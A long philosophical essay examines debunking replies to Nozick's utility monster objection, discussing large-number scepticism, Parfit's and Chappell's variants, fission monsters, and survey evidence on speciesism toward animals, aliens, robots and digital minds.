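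Baron (1993), in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, explains why the rule of thumb is reasonable. Poor people spend money on food and shelter, while rich people have already met the needs that money meets most easily. Moving money from the rich to the poor therefore usually increases total utility, unless it does too much damage to the incentive to work. Baron also considers utility monsters, imagined as people 100 times as sensitive to outcomes as others are. A vaccination policy might affect a few of them, but since anyone might be one, we do best by choosing what suits a typical person.

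We therefore learn from ordinary life to share things fairly evenly and to ignore the possibility of monsters, and a utilitarian can approve of both habits. Nozick's example removes the conditions that make these habits useful, because we know exactly who the monster is and its marginal utility is stipulated never to decline. If we still apply the habits, we may be reacting to the world we know rather than to the example.

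The mistake would have to be stronger than unconsciously taking the square root of everyone's welfare, since the monster's world would still have the higher total. But if each person's welfare feels like the base-2 logarithm of one more than its true amount, a person with one unit counts for 1, so the hundred people together count for 100 and the monster for only 16.6. Human feelings could follow this curve, but we can't tell from experiments on money and human lifespans what the curve looks like at 100,000 units of welfare in one life.

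### A mistake or a preference for equality

The subjects may not have made a mistake. Someone can know that the two distributions contain 100 units each and still want Ann and Ben to have the same amount. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that people often prefer a fairer distribution to a larger total, and prioritarians would also choose the even split. A person with either view would give the answers that Greene and Baron attribute to a misapplied rule of thumb.

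The fact that the answers depart from utilitarianism doesn't establish that they are errors. Baron writes that if utilitarianism is the correct standard, such departures show where our judgements need improvement, but if the critics are right, they show only why our judgements might fail to produce the best consequences by utilitarian standards. Since the argument is supposed to defend totalism, it can't assume totalism in order to identify the errors.

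Two of the findings do favour the mistaken-habit reading. The first is that judgements levelled off to an equivalent degree for utility and for goods. It would be a coincidence if a separate commitment to equality had the same strength as the declining value of money, so one habit applied in both places is a simpler explanation.

The other is the result about gambles. When Ann chooses between prospects for herself, the choice involves no inequality between people, so a dislike of inequality can't explain why she avoids risk. A habit of treating high utilities as less valuable can explain it.

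However, this evidence is less decisive than it looks, because refusing to bet one's present welfare on double or nothing is not obviously irrational. It would be irrational only if utility were defined as the quantity whose expected value a sensible person maximises, whereas the subjects' ratings expressed how good each outcome seemed on a numerical scale. If we use gambles to define how large a gain is, as Greaves suggests, then nobody who obeys expected utility theory can be risk averse about utility. The natural conclusion would be that the subjects' ratings didn't measure their utility accurately. In that case, their judgements about distributions of those ratings don't show that they mishandle utility.

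To separate the two readings better, researchers could explain to subjects that the ratings already account for how little a rich person gains from more money, check that they understood, and ask them to judge the distributions again. The preference for even shares should mostly disappear if it came from a misunderstanding, and survive if it came from a commitment to equality. A preference that survived might still be wrong, but its opponents would need a moral argument against it because they could no longer attribute it to a misunderstanding.

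### Numbers beyond intuition

Some philosophers reached a similar suspicion about large quantities without running experiments. They usually questioned the intuition against the repugnant conclusion, which involves an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls them Large Number Sceptics and counts John Broome, Alastair Norcross, Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö among them.

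In the simplest version of the argument, Broome says that numbers like tens of billions of people "are beyond intuition". He compares moral judgement to building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye because they had long experience with wood and stone. When people began to build long bridges from steel and concrete, that experience was no longer enough, and they needed calculations. Likewise, Broome thinks we must rely on theory to judge very large populations.

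The comparison with engineering is helpful, but it also raises a problem for totalists. Engineers trust their theory because they have tested it, and a bridge that falls down is evidence against it. We get no such evidence when a moral theory is wrong about a billion people. We judge moral theories largely by whether their principles seem right, and principles such as "more welfare is better than less" seem right because of the small cases we know. Harsanyi's theorem is the closest thing totalism has to an engineering calculation, and people accept its premises by thinking about a few individuals and some ordinary gambles. If intuition can't be trusted beyond the range of our experience, principles based on that experience may fail there too.

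Norcross applies the sceptical point to a comparison between many headaches and a human life. His question differs from the monster's, but in both a sum of benefits has to outweigh a terrible loss. One can also argue for such a trade in small steps, as in Karnofsky's example of a billion headaches, without asking anyone to picture a billion things. This follows Broome's advice, and it is more persuasive than scepticism alone because it gives a reason for the conclusion.

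Huemer's *In defence of repugnance* (2008) combines the two approaches. He offers several positive arguments for the repugnant conclusion and says that its opponents have only a bare intuition, which several distorting factors may influence. He also thinks that the theories that avoid the conclusion have consequences that are even harder to believe. He therefore considers the intuition against the conclusion one of the best candidates for revision. In *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), he adds that abstract, formal intuitions about value are often the least vulnerable to bias and so deserve more trust than most reactions to particular cases.

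Under Huemer's rule, the abstract principle that a larger total is better would count for more than our horror at the monster. But the monster's critics also have abstract principles, such as the principle that nobody's life is a resource for somebody else. This sounds as general as anything in totalism and doesn't refer to the monster. Huemer's rule helps the totalist only if we can say why the totalist's principle is more formal or less open to bias.

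Scepticism is also harder to apply because the monster differs from the repugnant conclusion. The repugnant conclusion involves a very large number of people, and a hundred people are easy to imagine. In the monster's case, the large quantity is the welfare in a single life, and the difficulty of imagining that much welfare is separate from the difficulty of grasping large numbers.

### Hangnails and torture

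Pummer grants that we can't imagine very large numbers but denies that this makes our intuitions about them worthless. His example, Hangnails for Torture, is the claim that for any session of excruciating torture lasting at least two years, some number of minute-long, mildly annoying hangnail pains would be worse, even if a different person had each one. Many people think this is false. A sceptic about that intuition replies that about 525,000 of these pains add up to only one year, and that a fair comparison might require us to imagine billions of years of them, whereas we imagine perhaps a few hundred and judge by that.

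Pummer asks what we would think if we could imagine larger amounts. He starts with amounts that we can already imagine. Two years of torture seem worse than four years of hangnail pain, and still seem worse as the four years double repeatedly to 128. If some enormous number of years of hangnail pain would eventually seem worse than the torture, we should lose at least a little confidence as the number rises towards it, but many of us lose none. Pummer concludes that people with these intuitions have a reason to think that the torture would still seem worse to them if they could imagine any number of years.

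Pummer considers an attempt to reverse the method. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, seem worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 should seem worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on. At this rate it would take about 630 billion hangnail pains to outweigh two years of torture, and the sceptic would have the number needed. But Pummer says that long before that, once the torture lasts minutes or hours, many people no longer find it clear that any number of hangnail pains would be worse, even though they can still imagine the numbers involved.

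Steady confidence in the first series is also what we would expect from someone who can't feel quantities. If respondents offer about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, their answers form a nearly flat line, and extending it won't show how much they would value the birds if they felt the numbers properly. If saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving 10, the flatness may begin well within the range that Pummer would say we can grasp, which includes 128 years of hangnails. The second series is better evidence because it shows that people's judgements respond to how long the torture lasts within that range.

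We can run the same test on the monster by repeatedly doubling its efficiency ratio, from 2 up to 128, and asking at each step whether it would be wrong to starve a hundred people to feed it. Many people will find this equally wrong at every step. We can then ask how to divide resources that nobody owns when the hundred people already have enough. Here many will probably become more willing to give the monster a large share as the ratio rises, just as we give a scarce drug to the patient it helps most. If so, a general inability to feel quantities can't explain why the same people respond to quantity in one case and not in the other. They seem instead to believe that the size of a gain matters to how we divide a windfall but not to whether we may starve someone.

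In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) argues that none of the experimental evidence for scepticism should convince us to distrust our intuitions about large numbers. He replies to Broome and Huemer, and also to Greene and Adam Cureton, who rely more on psychology. He considers the surveys about payments, people's diminishing sensitivity to lives lost or saved, the tendency of a single victim to move us more than a group does, and the limits of the brain's core number systems, which let us see at a glance that there are three cups on a table or that one crowd is larger than another.

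The evidence about core number systems seems especially weak. We can't tell at a glance whether a cheque is for $1,000,000 or $100,000, but we can read it, and we would be upset to receive the wrong one. A sceptic can answer that we may read a number correctly and still give it the wrong moral weight. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition*, a later defence of scepticism, relies on the claim that we imagine extraordinarily large quantities inexactly. This is surely true, but we could imagine them as too large as well as too small, so the sceptic still has to show that our inexactness favours the monster's critics.

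### Which side the error favours

Even if people underestimate large quantities, it doesn't follow that they underestimate the monster's claims. *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (Vinding, 2022) raises this problem in a related debate about value lexicality, the view that some bads, such as extreme suffering, are worse than any amount of others, such as mild discomfort. Opponents of this view say that its supporters can't comprehend a vast amount of discomfort. Vinding replies that comfortable people can't comprehend extreme suffering either, and that this second failure may well be larger. We know roughly what numbers are and what mild discomfort feels like, but some torture survivors say that people who haven't been tortured can't understand what they went through.

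Vinding also points out that studies of scope insensitivity compare different amounts of the same problem, not very different kinds of bads. They show that people don't offer much more to help a larger group, which conflicts with the plausible view that more victims deserve more help. But someone might think that ugly art is bad in itself and that no amount of it could be as bad as torture. It would be strange to attribute this view to an inability to imagine enough ugly paintings.

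In the monster's case there are at least two quantities that we might underestimate, the monster's welfare and the number of people who lose theirs. The result depends on which of them we shrink. Suppose that when we shrink a quantity, it feels like the base-2 logarithm of one more than its true size, as in the earlier example. The two worlds then feel like this:

| What we underestimate | The people keep everything | The monster takes everything |
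|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100,000 |
| The welfare in each life | 100 | 16.6 |
| The number of people | 6.7 | 100,000 |
| Both | 6.7 | 16.6 |

The people's world feels better, as the critics claim, only if we shrink the monster's welfare and count the people's in full. If we shrink both, the monster's world still feels better, though by much less than it should. The monster's world also feels better with eight billion people in place of the hundred, at 42.9 to the people's 32.9. The larger total still ranks higher under any rule that always gives a higher number to a larger total, provided we apply the same rule to both sides.

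Neglect of number should therefore make the sacrifice look better than it is, because a reader who can't tell a thousand deaths from a billion underestimates the harm. Caviola and Greene also note that one identifiable victim can affect us more than a hundred statistical ones, and in Nozick's story the monster is identifiable while its victims are an anonymous crowd. Neglect of number could mislead us even more in real decisions. Vinding observes that when a vast number of people seem to suffer only mildly, some of them are probably suffering terribly. If eight billion people each had to give up what looked like a modest amount, we would need to feel the size of that number to grasp how many of them might be ruined.

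A defender of the monster could make the weaker claim that our feelings stop growing above a certain level, so that both totals feel merely "large". The totals then seem equal, and our dislike of taking food from starving people decides the matter against the monster. This plausibly describes what happens when many people read Nozick. But it means that insensitivity to quantity only prevents the monster's gain from outweighing the objection. The objection itself comes from our dislike of making people starve for someone else's benefit, and the experiments on birds and lakes give us no reason to distrust that dislike.

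People can dislike the utility monster's claims even when the quantities are small. Suppose Ann and Ben have one unit of resources each and need it to survive, and a creature would get three units of welfare from each unit. If the creature takes both, total welfare rises from two to six. Many people will still think it would be wrong to starve Ann and Ben, even though six is an easy number to imagine. Broome's explanation doesn't cover this case, but Greene and Baron's could still apply, because people may discount the creature's later units even when there are only a few of them.

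## The argument that we picture the wrong monster

A reader trying to imagine the utility monster may well picture a greedy and very happy person, such as a king at a banquet. Suppose this king's life can be at most ten times as good as an ordinary life. If a hundred people give up everything for him, total welfare falls from 100 units to 10, so a utilitarian would also call the sacrifice wrong. Some defenders of utilitarianism think this explains the force of Nozick's example. In their view, readers correctly judge the creature they have imagined and err only in assuming that it matches Nozick's description.

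A reader can make this mistake without being insensitive to quantity. They may respond appropriately to the amount of welfare they imagine, but imagine far less than the monster has.

### A life millions of times better than ours

Derek Parfit raised this doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If billions of people live on starvation rations, a small fraction of the monster's resources could relieve a great deal of misery. For total welfare to be highest when the monster keeps those resources, its life would have to be millions of times as good as any life we know. In a passage that Barta quotes, Parfit compares the gap between that life and the best human life to the gap between the best human life and that of a barely conscious creature, such as one of Plato's "contented oysters". He concludes that we can't imagine the monster's life even dimly, which casts doubt on the force of the example.

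The comparison with oysters also supports Nozick's case. An oyster can't imagine a human life, but a human life is much better than an oyster's. Our failure to imagine a better kind of life is therefore weak evidence that no such life is possible.

How good the monster's life must be also depends on how much we give it. Its gain has to be enormous only if it must outweigh enormous losses. If we are allocating a single unowned unit of resources, the monster only has to gain slightly more from it than anyone else would. Parfit's doubt is therefore a serious problem for the claim that all humanity should perish for the monster, but it barely affects the claim that the monster should get that one unit.

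Parfit went on to describe a monster that he thought we could imagine. He replaced the one incredibly good life with an enormous number of lives barely worth living, as in the repugnant conclusion. A million people with a tenth of a unit of welfare each have 100,000 units between them, as much as the monster in the example, and none of their lives is hard to picture. A totalist who dismisses Nozick's monster as unimaginable therefore still has to deal with Parfit's.

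In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa doubts that Parfit's monster is any easier to imagine, since we can't picture enormous numbers of people either. He also doubts that we need to picture these things. We may be unable to grasp how good the monster's life is and still grasp that no amount of goodness would be enough. His example is the claim that for any population, even a hundred billion people with excellent lives, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Nobody suffers for the monster in this example, because the other people never exist, and a population of one has no inequality. Stroppa still expects most readers to find the claim deeply implausible.

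A totalist can reply that someone who says "no amount would be enough" may be thinking of a very happy person, then a somewhat happier one, and assuming the pattern continues. But this reply needs more support than the fact that the monster's life is hard to imagine. Parfit himself accepted that imaginary cases like Nozick's can partly test moral principles.

### Intuitions trained on ordinary cases

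The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a more general reason to distrust our reaction. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that our moral intuitions come from our upbringing, and that a good upbringing teaches principles suited to situations we are likely to meet. "Don't starve people for someone else's pleasure" is an excellent principle in a world without utility monsters. A utilitarian would want children to learn it so thoroughly that they still recoil when a philosopher describes a world where it fails. Hare thought that in such an unrealistic case we should set the intuition aside and work out what would be best for everyone affected.

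Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, defends the use of outlandish cases. Most people give up the principle that killing an innocent person is never permissible when they imagine that killing one is the only way to save Paris from a nuclear weapon. Few of us will ever face this choice, but the case still seems to refute the principle. Pummer notes that we can think coherently about the plot of Star Trek, and he thinks that if we understand the relevant details of a case, its strangeness alone doesn't make our intuition about it unreliable.

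Philosophers also disagree about whether a counterexample has to be possible. Barta thinks a merely possible monster can test a theory, and adds that someone may eventually build an artificial one. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that there is no theoretical reason to require possibility at all. If that is right, calling the monster impossible doesn't answer Nozick.

Hare could say, without inconsistency, that he supports killing one person to save Paris because of the consequences, not because of an intuition about the case. But someone who disregards unfavourable intuitions about fantastic cases can't rely on favourable ones either, and the most developed version of the wrong-monster argument relies on a favourable one.

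### Long lives and fast minds

The monster is easier to imagine if its welfare is spread over time. Chappell considers a monster that gets another century of excellent life from each sacrifice. None of its days has to be better than a happy person's best days. If an ordinary life of 80 years contains one unit of welfare, the monster can reach 100,000 units by living for eight million years.

Chappell doubts that so many years would add up to so much welfare. Chappell compares 50 more good years for certain with a gamble that has equal chances of 100 good years and instant death, assuming that old age causes no frailty. If each good year added the same amount to a life, both options would have the same expected value. But Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up the certain 50 years, which suggests that 100 years are less than twice as good as 50. A possible explanation is that much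 of our welfare comes from completing a few central projects. A normal lifespan is long enough for these, and the years after that add little. Eight million years might then be worth only slightly more than one full life.

The gamble is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone might refuse it out of caution. Only those who follow Greaves and use gambles to define the size of a gain have to conclude that the second 50 years are worth less. The explanation about projects is also questionable, because a being that expected to live for a million years could start projects that take that long.

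Long life doesn't automatically make someone a glutton either. If food does less good the more of it a person has in a given year, and this works the same way for everyone, total welfare is highest when every year of life gets the same amount of food. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a man called Methuselah who lives for 969 years, or about 12 lifetimes of 80 years. If he shares a fixed stock of food with a hundred ordinary people, he should get 12 of 112 shares, or about 11 per cent. To be entitled to 99 per cent, he would have to live for 9,900 lifetimes, or nearly 800,000 years. Such a monster is fairly easy to imagine, but he is much less monstrous because he would eat no more in any year than his neighbours did while they were alive.

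A fast mind, such as one of Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds, would leave its neighbours with less. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, it would have a thousand years of experience in each calendar year, and could fit eight million years of experience into 8,000 calendar years. If each year of its experience benefited as much from resources as a year of human life does, it should get 1,000 of every 1,100 shares from the start, or about 91 per cent. We can imagine any moment of this life, because it would be like a moment of ours. But Chappell's doubt about long lives still applies, since running a life faster doesn't make its thousandth century more valuable.

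### A pie for a hundred people

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, construct a utility monster from people with ordinary pleasures. They start from a view Lewis defended about what happens when a person divides in two, for example when surgeons put each half of the brain into a new body. On this view, there were two people all along, who shared one body until the division.

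In a thought experiment, six friends are about to share a cherry pie equally. The first sixth gives anyone 32 units of pleasure, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One friend then mentions that next week they will be divided into a hundred people. If those hundred people already share the friend's body, all of them enjoy whatever it eats. If that body gets the whole pie instead of one slice, the other five friends lose 160 units in total and the hundred people gain 3,100.

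Nobody in this example has an unimaginable life, yet one body gets all the pie. The example does require us to accept a disputed theory about what people are. A utilitarian can reject that theory, or can add up pleasure by stretches of life instead of by person. There is then only one eater to count, who gets 63 units from the whole pie, whereas six people sharing it get 192 in total. Briggs and Nolan consider the second reply promising, although its supporters must explain why a life that improves from misery to contentment seems better than the same life in reverse.

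Briggs and Nolan also describe a utilitarian who accepts the result because people who share a body matter as much as anyone else. But counting overlapping people separately gives strange results. Suppose Methuselah's personality takes 137 years to change completely, and every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people share his body on his 300th birthday, and all of them would enjoy a slice of cake. It is more plausible that we have miscounted than that giving him the cake is infinitely important.

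### A monster in agony

Chappell tries to make the example imaginable by changing how well off the monster is at the start. He first sets aside two familiar complaints about utilitarianism, that it demands too much and that it permits violations of people's rights, because many other examples raise them just as well. He thinks Nozick's case is distinctive because one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. To test whether that is absurd, he uses an asymmetry based on Parfit's work. There may be a limit to how good a life can be, but it is hard to believe in a limit to how bad one can be, because another year of agony would always make it worse.

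Chappell imagines a being that lives for an extremely long time and suffers terribly at every moment. He stipulates that nobody can kill it, because when he first published the idea online in 2018, a reader replied that killing the being would help it more than any amount of cake. Now suppose we find a great pile of resources that nobody owns. Anything in the pile that would spare a person a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Utilitarians would give it the whole pile, and Chappell agrees. If he is right, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's combined.

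He then makes the case harder by supposing that the resources already belong to people, who may die without them. He adds that there will be no later generations, to exclude any effect on them. Humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end early to relieve the being's remaining agony. Chappell grants that people can reasonably object to this, but he thinks it may be mere status quo bias to let the being suffer because we happened to start out with the resources. He says that losing his life would be very bad for him, but not nearly as bad as centuries of torture would be for the being.

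We can put this being into the world of a hundred people. Suppose it starts at −100,000 units of welfare and each unit of resources relieves 1,000 units of suffering. The totals are then as follows:

| Monster | The people keep everything | The monster takes everything | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's, starting at 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| Chappell's, starting at −100,000 | −99,900 | 0 | 99,900 |

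The gain is the same in both cases, so a totalist has equally strong reason to favour either monster. Anyone who would feed the second but not the first must think the monster's starting point matters, or must have failed to imagine one of them properly.

### Two explanations of the change

Chappell's first explanation is that we can't imagine Nozick's monster, so we picture a creature with limited welfare instead. Starving everyone for that creature would lower total welfare, so our horror is correct and doesn't conflict with utilitarianism. We can imagine the monster in agony, because we know what terrible suffering is and can picture more of it by supposing that the being lives longer.

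As evidence, he pointed out in 2018 that giving everything to Nozick's monster doesn't seem to have a good outcome. He suggested that the outcome would seem good if we were really imagining enough welfare to outweigh everyone's misery. But this assumes that enough welfare in one life would make the outcome seem good. A critic who rejects the value claim denies this, and will expect the outcome to seem bad however well we imagine it.

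The first explanation also requires an asymmetry between happiness and suffering. Pummer agrees that there is no worst possible life, because for any life of *n* days in hell, a life of *n* + 1 days there would be worse. He isn't sure whether there is a limit to how good a life can be. If good and bad lives must be alike in this respect, he thinks neither has a limit. Chappell would then lose his reason for calling Nozick's monster impossible. Chappell can defend the asymmetry with his point about projects. Finishing one's life's work may make further happy years less important, but it wouldn't make another year of torture any less bad.

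We may also fail to imagine the monster in agony, since eight million years of torture are as hard to picture as eight million years of bliss. A reader may think of one person being tortured and want it to stop, and would want this even if the suffering were too small to outweigh everyone else's losses. If we can discount an intuition because the reader imagined too little happiness, we should also be able to discount one that comes from imagining too little suffering.

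Chappell offers a second explanation for readers who insist that they can imagine Nozick's monster and still find the outcome bad. These readers may share the prioritarian concern for the worse off. Nozick's monster starts at a neutral level or better and soon becomes the best-off individual in the world, so its gains seem less urgent than relief for the monster in agony, which is the worst off. Chappell takes comfort in this explanation because utilitarians already have replies to prioritarians. They can treat the disagreement as minor or, like Greene and Baron, explain the intuition as a misapplied rule of thumb.

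If the first explanation is right, our reaction to Nozick's monster is no evidence against totalism. If the second is right, the reaction may reflect a moral reason to prefer the people's world. In that case, Chappell has shown that the monster is a familiar kind of counterexample, but not that we should accept its claims.

### Ten resources and ten sufferers

An anonymous referee gave Chappell a case that prioritarianism can't explain. The monster is at −220, and nine others are slightly better off, at −200 each. We have ten resources, and each can relieve two units of suffering for the monster or one unit for anybody else.

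If the monster gets all ten resources, it rises to −200, the same level as the others, and total welfare is −2,000. If everyone gets one resource, the monster rises to −218 and the other nine to −199, for a total of −2,009. Giving everything to the monster produces the larger total, helps the worst off most and makes everyone equal. Someone who still prefers to give everyone one resource must think it is better to spread benefits widely, even when this makes both the total and the distribution worse.

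Chappell disputes this preference. He argues that identical treatment is fair when people have identical interests, but here it means treating the one with greater needs no differently from those who are already better off. He also expects anyone with the opposite intuition to hold it tentatively. This seems right, but the case is milder than Nozick's example. Each of the nine gives up one unit of relief, while each of Nozick's hundred people gives up everything they have.

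The example reveals more if we keep adding resources. After the first ten resources, all ten individuals are at −200. Giving the monster another hundred would raise it to 0, and a hundred more would raise it to 200, while the other nine stayed at −200. The monster still gains twice as much from each resource as anyone else would, so a totalist will give it every one. Many people who willingly gave it the first ten will want to stop long before it is living in bliss beside nine individuals in misery.

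By that point, Chappell's monster has become much like Nozick's. The numbers are small throughout, so a failure to imagine enormous quantities can't easily explain why people change their minds. Chappell's second explanation fits better, since the change is in how well off the monster is compared with the others.

### Relief, bliss and priority

Someone could accept Chappell's verdict because they think relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, lists several philosophers who give suffering this special weight. Ingemar Hedenius, for example, held that no amount of good can counterbalance some suffering, and Joseph Mendola thinks we should improve the worst moment of experience in the world. Both could favour the monster in agony but refuse to starve anyone for the sake of Nozick's monster. Their agreement with utilitarians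 about the monster in agony therefore gives us no reason to adopt the utilitarian view of Nozick's.

To separate this view from prioritarianism, imagine a being that suffered for a million years and now feels nothing. Our resources could make it very happy, but it has no suffering left to relieve. A prioritarian who considers whole lives will still think it has a very strong claim, because its life has gone worse than anyone's, while someone who cares mainly about relieving suffering will not. If most of us would stop sending it resources once the pain ended, Chappell's example appeals to us more because of the agony than because of the low level of welfare.

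Pummer's Priority Monster shows where concern for the worst off can lead. He asks us to suppose that Jane, the worst-off person alive, is so miserable that her life is worth not living. Someone just as miserable for much longer would be worse off still, and there is no limit to how much longer that life could be. A Priority Monster is someone whose misery lasts so long that they are vastly worse off than Jane. On a prioritarian view, it may seem that we should spare the Priority Monster a mild headache instead of sparing Jane many years of misery, although almost everyone would help Jane.

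Pummer reaches this result in small steps. It seems better to give someone much worse off than Jane a benefit slightly smaller than the one we could give her. It seems better still to give a slightly smaller benefit to someone much worse off than that person. After enough steps, a tiny benefit to the Priority Monster is better than an enormous benefit to Jane. Prioritarians may be able to reject one of the steps, but utilitarians reject the first, because they hold that a smaller benefit is worth less whoever receives it.

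The Priority Monster and Chappell's monster are both in a terrible state, but our help gives Chappell's monster years of relief from torture and only cures the Priority Monster's headache. If we want to help Chappell's monster and not the Priority Monster, we must care about how much good our help does as well as about who is worst off. Utilitarians can welcome this conclusion, but it doesn't show that only the size of the benefit matters, since moderate prioritarians also give more weight to larger benefits.

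### Accepting what we can't imagine

The claim that nobody can imagine Nozick's case is too strong if it covers small versions, such as the one where the creature would have six units of welfare if it took what Ann and Ben need to survive. A life six times as good as a modest one is not obviously beyond our imagination, so the wrong-monster argument can at most explain why people object to large versions, where the creature's life is a million times as good.

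If I can't imagine the enormous monster's life, I shouldn't put much trust in my feeling that the sacrifice would be wrong. But I also can't trust a feeling that it would be right, and I can hardly claim to see that the monster's life is worth a hundred others. I would need a reason that doesn't depend on picturing the case.

We can have reasons to accept a claim about something we can't picture. Nobody can picture a figure with a thousand sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 999, but we can prove that its interior angles add up to 179,640 degrees. Similarly, someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and agrees that the utilities in his sum measure welfare can conclude, without imagining what it is like to be the monster, that the monster's world is better. The support for that conclusion comes entirely from the premises, not from the difficulty of imagining the monster.

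This works only if such a life is possible. If welfare has a ceiling far below 100,000 units, those who recoil from Nozick's monster and those who defend it are arguing about a being that can't exist. A utilitarian can then say that nobody will ever have to starve for it. That would be a good defence of utilitarianism, but not a reason to accept the monster's claims, since there could be no monster to make them.

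## The argument that the objection is human bias

Nozick's monster takes what it wants from us, and we are also the ones who judge whether it may. A defender of the monster can reasonably suspect that we would judge differently if other creatures had to pay. This suspicion leads to a debunking argument:

1. People give less weight to an interest when its holder is not human, even if the interest is equally strong.
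2. Species makes no moral difference in itself.
3. People object to the monster's claims mainly because the monster is not human and its victims are.
4. So the objection is poor evidence against those claims.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on where our intuitions come from, is that rejecting the monster's claims is inconsistent with how we justify our treatment of animals. We take land, food and labour from animals, and we often justify this by saying that human lives contain far more value than theirs. If a being with much greater welfare than ours reasons in the same way about us, we can't consistently reject its reasoning while still applying it to animals.

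### Equal minds, unequal treatment

People usually save humans before animals, but humans are more intelligent than most animals, so this preference alone doesn't show a species bias. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of species from that of intelligence in six studies with 2,217 participants. In one study, 250 Americans read about cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with the same mental capacities and capacity for pain. A human and a chimpanzee had a fatal disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. When both had the higher of two levels of mental capacity, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 per cent still favoured the human and 13.6 per cent favoured the chimpanzee. Disbelief doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had excluded people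 who rated the chimpanzees as less capable than the description said.

A second study came closer to the utility monster by including chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced to the human level or beyond. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53.3 per cent of people favoured saving the human, 28.9 per cent favoured saving the chimpanzee, and the rest thought it equally right to save either. When the human was more capable, 85 per cent favoured saving the human. Mental capacity therefore mattered to people, but less than species did.

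In a third study, 559 people compared humans with monkeys or with an imaginary alien species, the Atlans. They favoured humans less strongly over Atlans than over monkeys. When an Atlan had advanced mental capacities and a human had basic ones, the average answer was to flip a coin. Nozick's monster is more like an alien than like a farm animal, so studies of animals may exaggerate the bias against it.

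The capacity to suffer doesn't explain the priority people give to humans either. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes an experiment in which 203 people considered killing ten individuals to save a hundred of the same kind. Some participants read about puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and others about patients in a permanent vegetative state who could no longer feel anything. Those who read about the patients thought the killing was more wrong. This judgement doesn't reflect a belief that the patients would suffer more, though one could still defend it by appealing to their families or earlier wishes.

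Children seem to have much less of this bias. In a study of 249 children aged six to ten and 224 adults, 61 per cent of the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, while 71 per cent of the children would save the dogs. More than a third of the children would save one dog rather than one human. The children and adults had broadly the same beliefs about how intelligent humans and dogs are and how much they can feel. Adults may therefore have learned to put humans so far ahead, but they could still be right to do so, since adults have also learned many true things that young children don't know.

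Kahane and Caviola also report that people with more speciesist attitudes tend to have more racist and sexist ones, with moderate correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. But a belief can be true even if prejudiced people are more likely to hold it. Kahane and Caviola think it is premature to dismiss the priority people give humans altogether, since morally relevant factors may also contribute to it. They conclude that a defensible gap in status between humans and animals would be considerably smaller than the one most people believe in.

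The size of the bias may also depend on what is at stake. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) found in three studies that people usually consider it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, but that this difference shrinks or reverses for humans. Species bias helped to explain the extra weight people gave to human lives, but it played a smaller part in judgements about suffering once the researchers accounted for how much of a mind people thought each creature had. We should therefore expect the bias to be stronger when the monster demands our lives than when we compare its pain with ours.

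### Robots and digital minds

People may also deny that an artificial monster has the welfare we attribute to it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied reactions to imaginary robots that look and think exactly like humans. In the first of six experiments, each participant saw a photograph of a person and read that it showed either a human or an advanced robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with the robot. In later experiments, they denied that such robots had consciousness and other traits that are hard to observe, partly because robots are not biological. When the researchers described the robots as working in hazardous places, people were less inclined to believe that robots could understand being harmed, and less concerned about them.

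That last result looks like motivated reasoning, because having a dangerous job is no evidence that a worker can't understand danger. People similarly tend to play down the minds of animals they eat. But doubts about a robot's consciousness can be reasonable, since a machine could behave exactly like a person without feeling anything. Describing the robot as conscious made people more comfortable with it, although they still worried about what would remain distinctive about humans. The experiments measured comfort, beliefs about robots' traits and moral concern. Participants were not asked to give up human interests for a robot's greater ones, so the results don't show how people would divide resources with a sentient machine.

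In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what would happen if people created computer systems with subjective experience. The experts broadly expected the public to underestimate how much welfare such systems could have. They thought moderate support for protecting the systems from harm might emerge within a decade, but expected little support for full civil rights. These are guesses about future attitudes, and the sample probably included too many people who already considered digital minds important. If the guesses are right, people will often refuse a digital monster's claims because they don't believe in its welfare. Showing that they are wrong about its welfare would not show that they object to the claims of a monster whose welfare they accept.

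### What we do to animals

In *Humans are utility monsters*, Phil Goetz accuses people of inconsistency. He imagines one highly intelligent monster among a million lesser minds, with everything done for the monster's benefit. He then multiplies both numbers by nine billion, which gives nine billion monsters and nine quadrillion lesser minds. This is roughly our own situation, with humans as the monsters and animals as the lesser minds. He estimates that there are about a quadrillion ants alone. He says nobody adds up the squirrels' losses when people flood a valley to build a dam.

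Goetz says that most people have always respected their own utility monsters, so they are in no position to be indignant about Nozick's. He doesn't claim that we ought to give the monster what it wants. He also says that people who think no number of nematodes (tiny worms) could outweigh a human should have the opposite complaint about utilitarianism, because it implies that enough nematodes would outweigh us if they have any welfare at all.

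This last point weakens his comparison. If nobody counts the squirrels' losses, nobody has shown that our gains are larger, so the dam is not an example of utilitarian reasoning. We may just be ignoring the squirrels. If the monster ignored our losses in the same way, it would be bullying us and would not have a strong moral claim.

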